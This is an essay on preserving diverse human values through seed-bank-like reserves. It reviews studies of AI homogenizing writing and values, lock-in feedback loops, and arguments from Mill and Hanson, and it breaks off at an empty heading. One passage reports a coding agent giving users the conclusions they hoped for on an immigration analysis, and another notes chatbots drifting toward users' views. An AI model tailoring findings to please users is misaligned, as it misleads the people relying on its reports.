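# Seed Banks, Refugia and Cultural Heritage as Models for Preserving Diverse Human Values

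## What a reserve of values would be for

A reserve of values is anything people keep apart from the mainstream of a culture so that others can still learn from values lost elsewhere, compare them with their own or take them up again. The idea comes from conservation. Plant breeders keep old crop varieties in gene banks, facilities that hold seeds or other living material away from the fields, and ecologists study refugia, places where a population survives while conditions elsewhere become hostile to it. The case for doing something similar with values is that people's values may grow more alike if much of humanity consults a few similar artificial intelligence systems about what to do and think. Some of the variety may then disappear before anyone has judged whether it was worth keeping.

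Chevallier barley shows how this works for a crop. In 1820 John Andrews of Debenham, Suffolk, found an unusually fine plant in his field and multiplied the grain with the help of his landlord, Charles Chevalier (Science Societies, *Chevalier barley*, 2022). By the 1880s up to 80% of the barley in England derived from it, but by 1920 English farmers grew very little of it (Goddard, de Vos and colleagues, *Mapping of agronomic traits, disease resistance and malting quality*, 2019). Some seed survived in the gene bank of the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute in Norwich. Scientists there regrew it, and in 2012 they had half an acre, which led to the first Chevallier beer in nearly a century (John Innes Centre, *Beer brewed from Victorian barley variety*).

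Moral outlooks go out of use too. In England around 1800, the code of honour required a gentleman to answer a public insult with a challenge to a duel, and he could lose his standing among his peers if he did not. Within a few generations Englishmen had stopped fighting duels. Readers today can learn from surviving documents when a challenge was due and what the seconds had to do. But reading cannot put them in the position of a man for whom refusal was unthinkable, because that position depended on many other people who would have shunned him. A Chevallier seed needs soil, weather and a farmer, but it can grow whatever the farmer believes.

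Chevallier barley was close to a monoculture in its day, and the duelling code was the ordinary view of the class that lived by it, yet both faded. So a reserve of values would have to include what most people now take for granted, as well as minority traditions.

### Values, diversity and homogenization

A *value* here is something a person or group treats as worth pursuing, honouring or protecting, and cites as a reason for action. Such values are hard to infer from behaviour. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that they emerge through social practice and are not properties of people that an observer can extract. Her example is the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of the Balinese cockfight, where a man may stake a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is visibly outmatched. The men bet this way to show allegiance and save face, but someone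 who saw only a ledger of the bets might think them reckless or bad at arithmetic. A reserve that stored only the ledger would therefore fail to preserve the values behind the bets.

*Value diversity* is how many distinct value outlooks people hold, how evenly people are spread across them, and how different the outlooks are from each other. These three parts come from *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007). Stirling calls them variety, balance and disparity, and argues that diversity requires all three. He illustrates disparity with an example from ecology, in which twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Similarly, four congregations that differ over the date of a festival add less to value diversity than four communities that disagree about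 whether the individual, the family, God or the land comes first.

Diversity is a property of groups. Baum and Owe (2024) point out in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that it makes no sense to ask how diverse a single frog is, though one can ask how diverse a frog and a human are together. *Homogenization* is therefore a fall in a population's diversity, and it can happen even if each person's own output or thinking improves. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled studies in which generative AI raised the quality or novelty of individual work while reducing diversity across people.

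It also matters whether people's values have become more alike or only the words they use to express them. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared code that contestants submitted to Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike. Contestants even converged on 42 as their "random" starting number, a programmers' habit that began as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel and that AI assistants seem to have reinforced. But Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had converged. If moral talk behaves like code, people could start to phrase their convictions in the same way and still disagree.

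### Counting outlooks

Variety and balance fit into one number. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who hold outlook $i$. Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

gives the uncertainty about which outlook a randomly chosen person holds. Entropy is a poor measure of diversity as it stands. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the second twice as diverse, yet its entropy, in base-two logarithms, is 4.0 against 3.0. The remedy is to ask how many *equally common* species would produce the same entropy. The answer is $\exp(H)$, the effective number of species, or here of outlooks.

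Suppose a population is split evenly among four outlooks. Then its entropy is $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$, and $\exp(H) = 4.0$. If one outlook grows to 85% and the others shrink to 5% each, the large share contributes 0.138 to the entropy and each small one 0.150, so $H \approx 0.588$ and $\exp(H) \approx 1.8$. The population still has four outlooks, but by this measure it is less diverse than one split evenly between two.

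Jost's formula gives a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare types. A plain count ignores the types' shares, $\exp(H)$ weighs each type in proportion to its share, and the "order 2" version, $1/\sum p_i^2$, gives extra weight to common types.

| Shares of four outlooks | Plain count | $\exp(H)$ | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5% | 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
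| 97, 1, 1, 1% | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

No outlook has died out in any row, so someone who only listed surviving traditions would see no change at all.

The number has two weaknesses when applied to values. It does not measure disparity, so four near-identical outlooks and four irreconcilable ones both score 4.0. It also depends on where the analyst draws the lines between types. Jost shows that splitting every type into two equal halves always doubles the result, which is appropriate only when the halves are really distinct. Moral outlooks lack the reasonably settled taxonomy that species have, so any published figure for "the number of value systems" would depend on a classification that somebody could dispute.

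Pooling a whole population can also hide whether its diversity lies within communities or between them. Two villages of equal size, each unanimous in its own distinct outlook, together have an effective number of 2, all of it from the difference between the villages. If the villagers mix until each village is split half and half, the pooled number is still 2, but the villages are now indistinguishable. In Jost's terms, the diversity within communities has risen from 1 to 2 and the diversity between them has fallen from 2 to 1. This is a loss for a reserve, because each outlook may no longer have the institutions, festivals and teachers that supported it when a whole village shared it.

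### Three uses

The revived Chevallier served three purposes, and each has a counterpart for values.

The obvious use of a reserve is **restoration**, which means bringing back something that had fallen out of use. With barley, farmers grow an abandoned variety again and brewers buy the malt. With values, people would again live by an outlook that had lapsed and give it as their reason for acting.

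A reserve also lets people **measure** how far the mainstream has moved. Goddard and colleagues describe Chevallier, a barley that predates modern breeding, as "a baseline for the impacts of barley improvement". They grew it in Norwich between 2013 and 2017 beside Tipple, a malting barley from 2004. Chevallier averaged 120 to 145 cm in height and Tipple 70 to 91 cm, and Chevallier suffered more from mildew. In a small preliminary malting test, however, the varieties differed significantly on only two measures. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the most obvious gains since Chevallier's introduction have been in traits such as height, yield and resistance to falling over, and less in the malt. Without the old seed, the only evidence on that point would have been the writings of Victorian maltsters.

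People who want to know how far their society's morals have shifted have to reconstruct the past from a present-day point of view. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tried to supply an outside point of comparison, using a vintage language model trained only on text from before 1930. The study randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either this model or a current AI model, and to predict how their model would judge morally contested situations. Those who used the vintage model became less inclined than the others to think of the past as more moral than the present. This suggests that a stored record can change how people see themselves relative to an earlier time, but not that the comparison was accurate. Yakura and colleagues say themselves that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed.

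The remaining use is **recombination**, the supply of material for something new. Goddard and colleagues studied lines bred from a cross between Chevallier and Tipple, and located a stretch of Chevallier's chromosome 7H that reduces leaf spotting. *Bringing Barley Back*, a study of heritage varieties as a source of resistance to the fungal disease fusarium head blight, lists a Chevallier type among the resistant ones. A breeder may want that resistance without wanting the plant's other traits. Similarly, a reformer might take an idea of hospitality, or of duty to descendants, from a tradition while rejecting its other commitments.

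Often nobody can predict which use will matter. McHugh reports in *The Ark-Builders Saving Fragile Bits Of Our World* that the founder of San Diego's Frozen Zoo, a collection of living animal cells, liked to quote the line "You must collect things for reasons you don't yet understand". In the 1980s the zoo froze cells from a black-footed ferret, before anyone had cloned a mammal from adult cells. In 2020, scientists used those cells to clone the ferret.

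Whether a reserve would work depends on its use, because the uses have very different requirements. Measurement requires a reliably dated record that nobody has since altered, but it doesn't require anyone to still hold the values recorded. Recombination requires parts that someone can still understand. Restoration requires nearly everything: the reasons, the practices and enough people to hold one another to them. A collection could therefore be useless for restoration and still be good for measurement.

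### Two forms

A reserve can be a **stored record**, made of texts, recordings, survey answers or models, with nobody living by the values it records. Or it can be a **living refuge**, made of people who still practise those values. Records can stay fixed, but people argue, adapt and marry outsiders, and some of their children leave. People also have their own purposes. A community that keeps a day of rest does so because it believes it should, not to preserve the practice for others.

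The Rosetta Disk, which McHugh describes, is an extreme example of a stored record. The Long Now Foundation, a group concerned with very long time spans, etched texts from more than 1,500 languages into nickel, in letters readable with simple magnification. This solves the problem of obsolete file formats, but the foundation's Andrew Warner told McHugh that people have no real way of passing information across thousands of years without some shared culture.

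The distinction roughly matches the one biologists draw between keeping material outside its habitat (*ex situ*) and keeping a population alive where it grows (*in situ*). A seed in cold storage, at Norwich or in the Svalbard vault in the Arctic, is still alive. Values have no equivalent, because a book about honour only describes honour, much as a drawing of a barley plant only shows what the plant looks like.

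### Who has used the image

Few writers have developed the idea of a reserve for values. Writers on AI have used the biology mostly to describe the danger. Schmer-Galunder retells the political scientist James Scott's history of German scientific forestry, in which foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and eliminated the undergrowth. Output rose, and the harm to soil and trees became visible only after several generations, when foresters had to reintroduce birds and insects by hand. Schmer-Galunder sees the same logic in AI that encodes one dominant culture, and uses the philosopher Yuk Hui's word "technodiversity" for the variety of technological paths that would be lost. Her answer there is to maintain the conditions for plurality, which would prevent the loss of values rather than store them. McHugh's essay does discuss arks and vaults, for languages as well as ice and animal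 cells, but mainly as protection against climate change and globalization.

The nearest thing to a proposal for such a reserve concerns music. In *Avoiding an AI-imposed Taylor's Version of all music history*, Collins and Grierson (2024) imagine an AI so devoted to Taylor Swift that it re-records every song in existence in her voice. Their list of defences includes "protective silos, reservations and libraries" for human culture. They say a widely distributed and varied organisation would be safest, because a single site is vulnerable, and they raise serious questions about who does the curating. They also suggest a world library of voice models, so that no one voice could take over.

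The paper is half satire, and this passage is a short paragraph alongside suggestions such as banning commercial music. Collins and Grierson also worry about an AI that falsifies the archive, whereas the concern about values is that the archive survives but people stop caring about what is in it. Their phrase still covers both forms of reserve, if silos and libraries are stored records and a reservation is a place where people keep playing music. Their two cautions, about single sites and about curators, apply to values with little adjustment.

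### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case for a reserve runs as follows:

1. AI narrows the range of values people hold.
2. The loss matters.
3. The variety can be kept out of reach of the narrowing.
4. What is kept can later be used.

The later sections test these premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. On the narrowing of values, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a feedback loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, reinforce them in what they generate, and then learn from the result. The hypothesis concerns beliefs at least as much as values. If it is wrong, a reserve is no longer urgent but still has some purpose, since the duelling code and Chevallier both disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI.

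One objection to the premise that the loss matters is that some variety is only error. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) examines this objection for ideas, testing whether the human ideas that AI rarely produces are valuable ones it misses or bad ones it avoids. The study covered 66 models and concluded that these ideas do not look like low-quality variation that AI can safely omit. It is unclear whether this finding applies to values. Researchers can at least ask judges to rate an idea, but judges rate an outlook from within an outlook of their own. Few people today, for example, would count the end of duelling as a loss. Stirling adds that deliberate diversification by definition gives room to options one otherwise rates lower, so a reserve has a drawback even when it works.

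The premises are also in tension with one another. The more a population's values narrow, the harder it is to protect a reserve from that narrowing, because the curators who choose its contents and the readers who later open it belong to that population. An essay in the magazine The Point warns that AI could make the concepts that guide a culture less intelligible. If that happened, a record of those concepts could survive intact without anyone being able to use it. It is therefore easiest to build a reserve while the narrowing is still mild, when the need for one is hardest to show.

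## Whether AI is making human values more alike

Debates about AI and homogenization often conflate three claims: AI systems give similar answers, people who use AI write and think up similar things, and people who use AI come to hold similar values. The case for a reserve depends on the third claim, which does not follow from the other two. There is fairly good evidence that people who use AI write more alike. Researchers have also shown that AI systems' answers cluster, though less tightly than early reports suggested. The few direct tests of values have found that AI can shift people's priorities, but not that it makes their values more alike.

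### How similar AI answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 70 language models answered 100 open-ended requests of the kind people type into chatbots, using 50 answers to each request from each model. The study measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Identical texts have a similarity of 1 and unrelated texts a similarity near 0. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

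These figures make the effect look larger than it is, because two answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this resemblance by comparing answers with different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this resemblance does not explain the whole effect.

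Counting ideas is more informative than measuring distances between embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons, $\exp(H)$, was 6.2, but some answers listed several metaphors. Among those that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. Human writers have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot survey of people, but they suspected that AI had written most of the responses and did not use them as a baseline.

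*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reviews the likely causes of clustering. Some groups appear rarely in the text that models learn from, models overproduce whatever is most common in that text, and the further training that makes them helpful and safe narrows their output further.

AI systems do not cluster on every task, however. Seventy-three teams of researchers analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the same problem 20 times each and compared them with 20 of the human teams. Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as a human team did (17.9 on average against 15.9), and Claude Code tried 52.9. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude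 that Codex matched the humans' variety of method and Claude Code exceeded it. But counting models can overstate how varied an agent's methods are. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, a common alternative.

The agents' conclusions also depended on what the user wanted. Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis in 10% of its runs under neutral instructions and in 90% when the researchers told it to look for supporting results, although its estimates hardly changed. An AI that gives each user the conclusion they hope for is unreliable on immigration policy, but it would not make users' views more alike.

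### What happens to people's writing

The controlled studies mentioned earlier, in which AI improved individual work and reduced variety across people, mostly concern stories and ideas. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) looked at culture. In it, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some writers in each group, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed.

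Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations ($d = 0.44$), usually called a small to medium effect. AI moved Indian essays toward unaided American writing ($d = 0.22$) more than it moved American essays toward unaided Indian writing ($d = 0.12$). A simple classifier could identify the writer's country 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. On the emails alone, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing.

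Some of this follows directly from the same AI having written much of the text. It supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Few of the writers seem to have changed their subject. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, yet only 5 of 36 Indians with AI wrote about Christmas, compared with 3 of 24 without it. The descriptions changed more. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali, while a writer with AI described sweets, new clothes and a time of "happiness and warmth". The second essay did not mention the religious reason for the festival, though its writer may well still worship.

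Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants a short values questionnaire after the writing tasks to check that the Indians and Americans differed, which they did on eight of ten values. They did not use it to test whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values, so the experiment is good evidence about how people write but almost none about what they value.

Convergence in form may also help people produce new things. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that standardized language moves easily between fields, which lets people combine ideas that specialist vocabularies had kept apart. Ghafouri predicts that variety will fall and then recover through new combinations, in a U-shaped path, if people treat AI output as raw material rather than simply accepting it. The paper offers a framework without new data, and its examples come from screenwriting, drug discovery and architecture.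 If the framework holds for values, people might build outlooks that nobody has held before. But people can combine two moral traditions only if both are available, and a new blend does not replace the traditions that went into it.

### Values before and after a conversation

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants discussed it before advising with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary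 of the considerations.

The people who chatted with an AI shifted towards personal goals such as achievement, and away from social ones such as tradition and care for others. They moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale relative to the readers ($d$ = 0.37 to 0.51), in much the same direction whichever AI they used. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

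A shared shift is not convergence. Suppose person $i$ scores $x_i$ on some value and a chatbot moves everybody by the same amount $c$. The new scores are $x_i + c$, so the average changes and the differences between people stay exactly as they were. For people to become more alike, those far from some point $m$ have to move further than those near it. In the simplest case

$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + k(m - x_i), \qquad 0 < k < 1,$$

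and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, shrinks by the factor $1-k$. Rahman and colleagues therefore tested spread separately. They found no convergence in which values people put first. They did find, at the last questionnaire, that the people who had chatted differed less than before in how *sharply* they ranked some values above others. Relative to the readers, this fall amounted to 39% of the original spread.

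Different participants received very similar AI replies about the same dilemma, with an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages. Yet in this study the replies produced no detectable agreement about what matters most. The test could reliably detect only a change of about 23 degrees on the circle on which psychologists arrange these values, and the observed narrowing was 5 degrees, so the test could easily have missed a modest convergence.

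In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models, while a control group chatted about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Yet the standard deviation of their opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, though not clearly more than in the control group ($p = 0.07$), and the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not close. When other citizens had earlier discussed the same proposals with each other in organised "deliberative polls", the partisan gap narrowed by 0.31 points. On this evidence, talking to other people brings opinions together more than talking to an AI does.

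AI can change moral judgements for longer when someone sets it up to do so. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency where a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness where it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 just after the conversation ($d = 0.83$) and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Mild ratings, which only 26 people gave, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 ($d = 1.58$) and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change.

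Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out as the explanation. If they are right, the experiment comes close to the equation above, with $m = 5$, because the chatbot pushed everyone towards the midpoint. It shows that a chatbot with a single target could make people's judgements more alike. Commercial chatbots are not instructed to push users towards one target, and they seem to shift towards their users' positions more than users shift towards theirs. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary conversations about contested motions barely moved the human participants, while the models moved by an average of 1.2 points on a rating scale, mostly towards the user's side.

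### The feedback loop

All of these experiments follow individuals for two weeks at most. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which the previous section introduced, concerns what happens over many generations of AI models. The proposed loop runs as follows:

1. A company trains a model on what people have written and on their ratings of its answers.
2. Many people consult the model, and some adopt part of what they read.
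3. Their later writing and ratings carry the model's influence.
4. The company trains the next model on that material, as though it were independent evidence of what people think.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* turns this into a mathematical model. Each of $N-1$ people tries to estimate some unknown quantity from noisy measurements of their own. They report their beliefs to an AI, which gives each report a weight $\lambda_1$, pools them and broadcasts the result. Each person then gives the broadcast a weight $\lambda_2$. People do not realise that the broadcast already contains their own opinion, so they count it twice. With every trip round the loop, the recycled confidence grows by a factor of

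$$R = (N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 .$$

If $R$ is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while fresh measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh later evidence, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, $R$ is exactly 1 when both weights are 0.1 and 4 when both are 0.2.

This result is about error more than diversity. When $R$ is below 1, everyone in the model still ends up with the same belief, but that belief is true. Consensus is unavoidable because everyone is measuring the same quantity. People who disagree about whether family or individual freedom comes first may not be making noisy measurements of a single quantity, and the model cannot represent disagreements that more evidence would not resolve. Its weights are also hard to estimate. According to the paper, people tend to trust each report less as the group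 grows, which keeps $R$ down.

The paper's simulation uses 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, in place of people. Each copy starts with an opinion from the Reddit forum Change My View and repeatedly consults an "authority", another copy that summarises what the group thinks. On all four topics the group converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and results in such simulations depend heavily on the language model used. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), simulated groups started with a spread of opinion of 0.47. After 20 rounds, the spread was 0.08 in a group running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 in one running on Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers gave the agents group identities, those running on GPT-4.1 moved further apart. Since the two versions of Claude behaved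 so differently, neither can safely be assumed to behave like people.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* takes its real-world evidence from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. But on the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

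The researchers call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. They are not certain why the drops occurred, and other things may have changed around the same dates. The topics people bring up with a chatbot are also an imperfect measure of what they value. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may have lost interest in religion, or may now prefer to ask a priest.

### What would settle the question

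In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed four decades of the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. They found that national values had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries diverged from the rest, although neighbouring countries grew more alike. This is hard to reconcile with the economist Robin Hanson's claim of a global monoculture. It is not evidence against AI making values more alike, because nearly all the data predate generative AI, and national averages can diverge while variety within each country falls. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because AI could be pulling values together while other forces push them apart, and the survey would record only the net result.

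A convincing test would be a randomized trial that ran for at least a year in several countries and measured values before, during and well after the period of AI use. Participants would answer without access to AI, partly in their own words. The main outcome would be the spread of values within and between communities, but analysts would also have to track rare outlooks, which can disappear without changing the standard deviation much. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, detecting a 5% fall in the standard deviation would take about 3,000 people per group, while Rahman and colleagues had 50.

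Finding a control group is also difficult, because Teng and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, and people who avoid AI still read and talk to those who use it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests a partial solution, a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could give some communities an ordinary chatbot and others a chatbot whose answers are altered to draw on many outlooks. Both groups would use AI, and they would differ only in how uniform its answers were. If values narrowed more in the communities with the ordinary chatbot, and stayed narrower after the trial ended, that would be strong evidence for the premise.

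## Why value diversity might be worth keeping

In November 2001 the member states of UNESCO, the cultural agency of the United Nations, declared in Article 1 of the *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* that "cultural diversity is as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". This claim applies to moral outlooks as well as to music and dress, because the preamble counts value systems as part of culture. The states adopted the declaration by acclamation, according to UN News' *In a first, UNESCO adopts universal declaration on cultural diversity*, but they gave little argument for this claim. Article 1 calls diversity a source of exchange, innovation and creativity, and Article 3 adds that it widens people's options.

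Nature would carry on with far fewer species. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, notes that about 99.9% of the species that ever existed have disappeared, and that we do not regret the loss of the dinosaurs. Biologists who call diversity necessary usually mean, more narrowly, that it helps particular species survive. Variation within a species makes it more likely that some members will survive a change in conditions. Species that share a habitat also depend on each other, in a food chain for example, so the loss of a few can endanger the rest.

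Values show a little of this mutual dependence. Monks who live on alms need households that earn money and think it right to give some away. But most outlooks could survive if most others vanished. Article 1 is more plausible as a claim about adaptation, and adaptation is also the main reason plant breeders give for keeping old crops.

### Insurance against unknown needs

A society may one day face a problem that its own values are poorly suited to, and find help in an outlook that had fallen out of use. If paid work became scarce, for example, people who had tied their self-respect to a job might learn something from monastic or aristocratic traditions in which self-respect never depended on having one.

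Suppose that each outlook has a chance $p$ of helping with some future problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ outlooks will help is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each outlook has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten outlooks, 64% with twenty and 87% with forty. Each added outlook raises the chance by less than the one before. These figures also assume that outlooks succeed or fail independently, which closely related outlooks do not. Twenty variants of one tradition might be little better than one, so a reserve that serves as insurance should collect a moderate number of very different outlooks before it tries to be complete.

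Acting early matters because the loss of values may be irreversible. Recording them now lets people decide later whether the record is worth keeping, a choice they will not have if nobody makes one. Economists call the worth of keeping such a choice open its option value. This value cannot be negative for someone who is free to decline the option, assuming that later people would choose well among the stored values. If they might revive something disastrous, keeping the option open could do more harm than good.

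The comparison with crops is weakest on what counts as a need, because people do not agree about moral failures the way farmers agree that a fungus has ruined the harvest. Some people see the decline of religious belief as a catastrophe and others see it as a liberation, so they would give different values for $p$ and for the benefit. Heyd accepts that preserving species can be useful to agriculture and medicine but finds the usefulness of preserving cultures more debatable. The philosopher David Ingram argues that globalization can threaten people's physical survival by removing the traditional practices they rely on for food. Heyd replies that in such cases adapting to modern conditions may serve a community better than protection would.

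Still, some events, such as famine, civil war and widespread despair, are disasters on nearly every outlook, and the insurance argument is fairly strong for those. It is much weaker as a reason to preserve an outlook that people might later prefer, because that preference would itself be a change in values, and someone would have to explain why the change was an improvement.

### Experiments in living

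John Stuart Mill thought that people learn how to live partly by seeing how other lives turn out. In *On Liberty* (1859) he defended different "experiments of living", arguing that nobody knows in advance which customs are best. Mill had gone through something like an experiment himself. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, and he made reforming the world his aim in life. At twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, realised he would not, and became depressed. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he might not have had it to read if everyone in his country had been a strict Benthamite. He remained a utilitarian but gave much more weight to feeling and character from then on.

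Mill applied the same reasoning to whole peoples. As Heyd recounts, he believed that Europe had escaped stagnation through its "remarkable diversity of character and culture", and feared that mass education, easy communication and trade were wearing that diversity away. In another book, though, he welcomed the mixing of nationalities and assumed that "sufficient examples are sure to remain" of the original types, an assumption that people who want a reserve of values doubt.

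Heyd objects that a real experiment needs a designer who controls the relevant variables, and no one designs cultures that way. This objection doesn't seem decisive, since epidemiologists learn a great deal from comparisons that nobody designed. The greater difficulty is that people with different values may disagree about which results are good, whereas epidemiologists agree on what illness is. An Amish farmer and a software entrepreneur, for example, might each see the other's life as a failed experiment. People who have lived by both outlooks, such as converts and emigrants, are better placed to compare them, but they are unusual because most of them left one outlook for a reason.

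He also argues that someone who wants to explore the range of human experience needs many options within one rich culture, not many cultures. That is true of careers and hobbies, but some options exist only where a community shares them. For example, one person can rest on the Sabbath anywhere, but a whole town has to take part for all business to stop that day.

Heyd finds an argument from the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh more convincing. Parekh says that no culture expresses the full range of human values, so each benefits from an outside view of itself, even when its members could never adopt another culture's way of life. This argument suits a reserve because it needs no agreed measure of success and, as Heyd observes, it supports conserving cultures that are no longer living. A reader who finds the duelling code repellent can still learn from it how much people's conduct may depend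 on the fear of being shunned.

### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson's claim of a global monoculture is part of a more alarming argument for variety. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares humanity to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers quickly enough for the speed and the bends. In his view, natural selection keeps cultures on course, but only if there are enough different cultures and those with harmful customs fail fast enough, given how quickly customs and circumstances change.

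Hanson argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, which changed slowly and faced frequent war, famine and disease. When one of them adopted ruinous customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. In his account, nation-states then merged these cultures into a few hundred, and a worldwide elite has since merged those into one. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace and wealth, and activists keep changing customs for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson's worry is about norms that nobody can change alone, such as the old duty to accept a challenge to a duel, and does not extend to technology or business methods, which individuals can vary by themselves.

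The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, makes clear why the number of cultures matters. Let $z_i$ measure some custom in culture $i$, and let $w_i$ be the factor by which that culture grows in a generation. The average level of the custom then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} \;+\; \frac{\operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w} .$$

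The covariance term measures selection between cultures, and the other term measures change within them. For example, suppose two cultures start at equal size. One has a custom ($z=1$) and grows by 20%, while the other lacks it ($z=0$) and does not grow. The covariance is 0.05 and the average growth factor is 1.1, so selection raises the share of people with the custom from 50% to about 54.5%. With only one culture, the covariance is zero and only internal change remains. If that change is harmful, there is no other culture to take over.

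The equation measures a culture's survival, which is different from its goodness. Hanson thinks falling fertility is the most plausible case of harmful drift. But he also suggests that people are reverting to the habits of their foraging ancestors, and the results he lists include more leisure, more democracy and less war. Many people would call these improvements even if they shortened the culture's life. He replies that a lineage that dies out cannot achieve anything further. This is a good reason to want one's values to last, but it doesn't show that whatever lasts is worth having. Hanson expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish to dominate the world within a few centuries if trends continue, but he doesn't present this as a solution because he thinks they would then drift too.

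A reserve also wouldn't provide what Hanson's argument calls for, because he thinks variety helps only if selection acts on it, and a reserve protects outlooks that selection would have removed. If he is right, the world needs many independent communities that succeed or fail on their own, and a collection of records would contribute almost nothing. The ways he mentions to restore selection include more poverty, war and disease, at what he calls "obviously severe costs".

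Jackson and Medvedev's survey evidence gives one reason to doubt Hanson, and the history of duelling gives another. The English gave up duelling without being replaced by a rival people, which suggests that a culture can drop a harmful norm through argument, law and changing fashion. Hanson could answer that this was luck and isn't guaranteed to happen again. There is still a more modest reason to keep other outlooks within reach, since people argue better about their own norms when they have something to compare them to.

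### Diversity for its own sake

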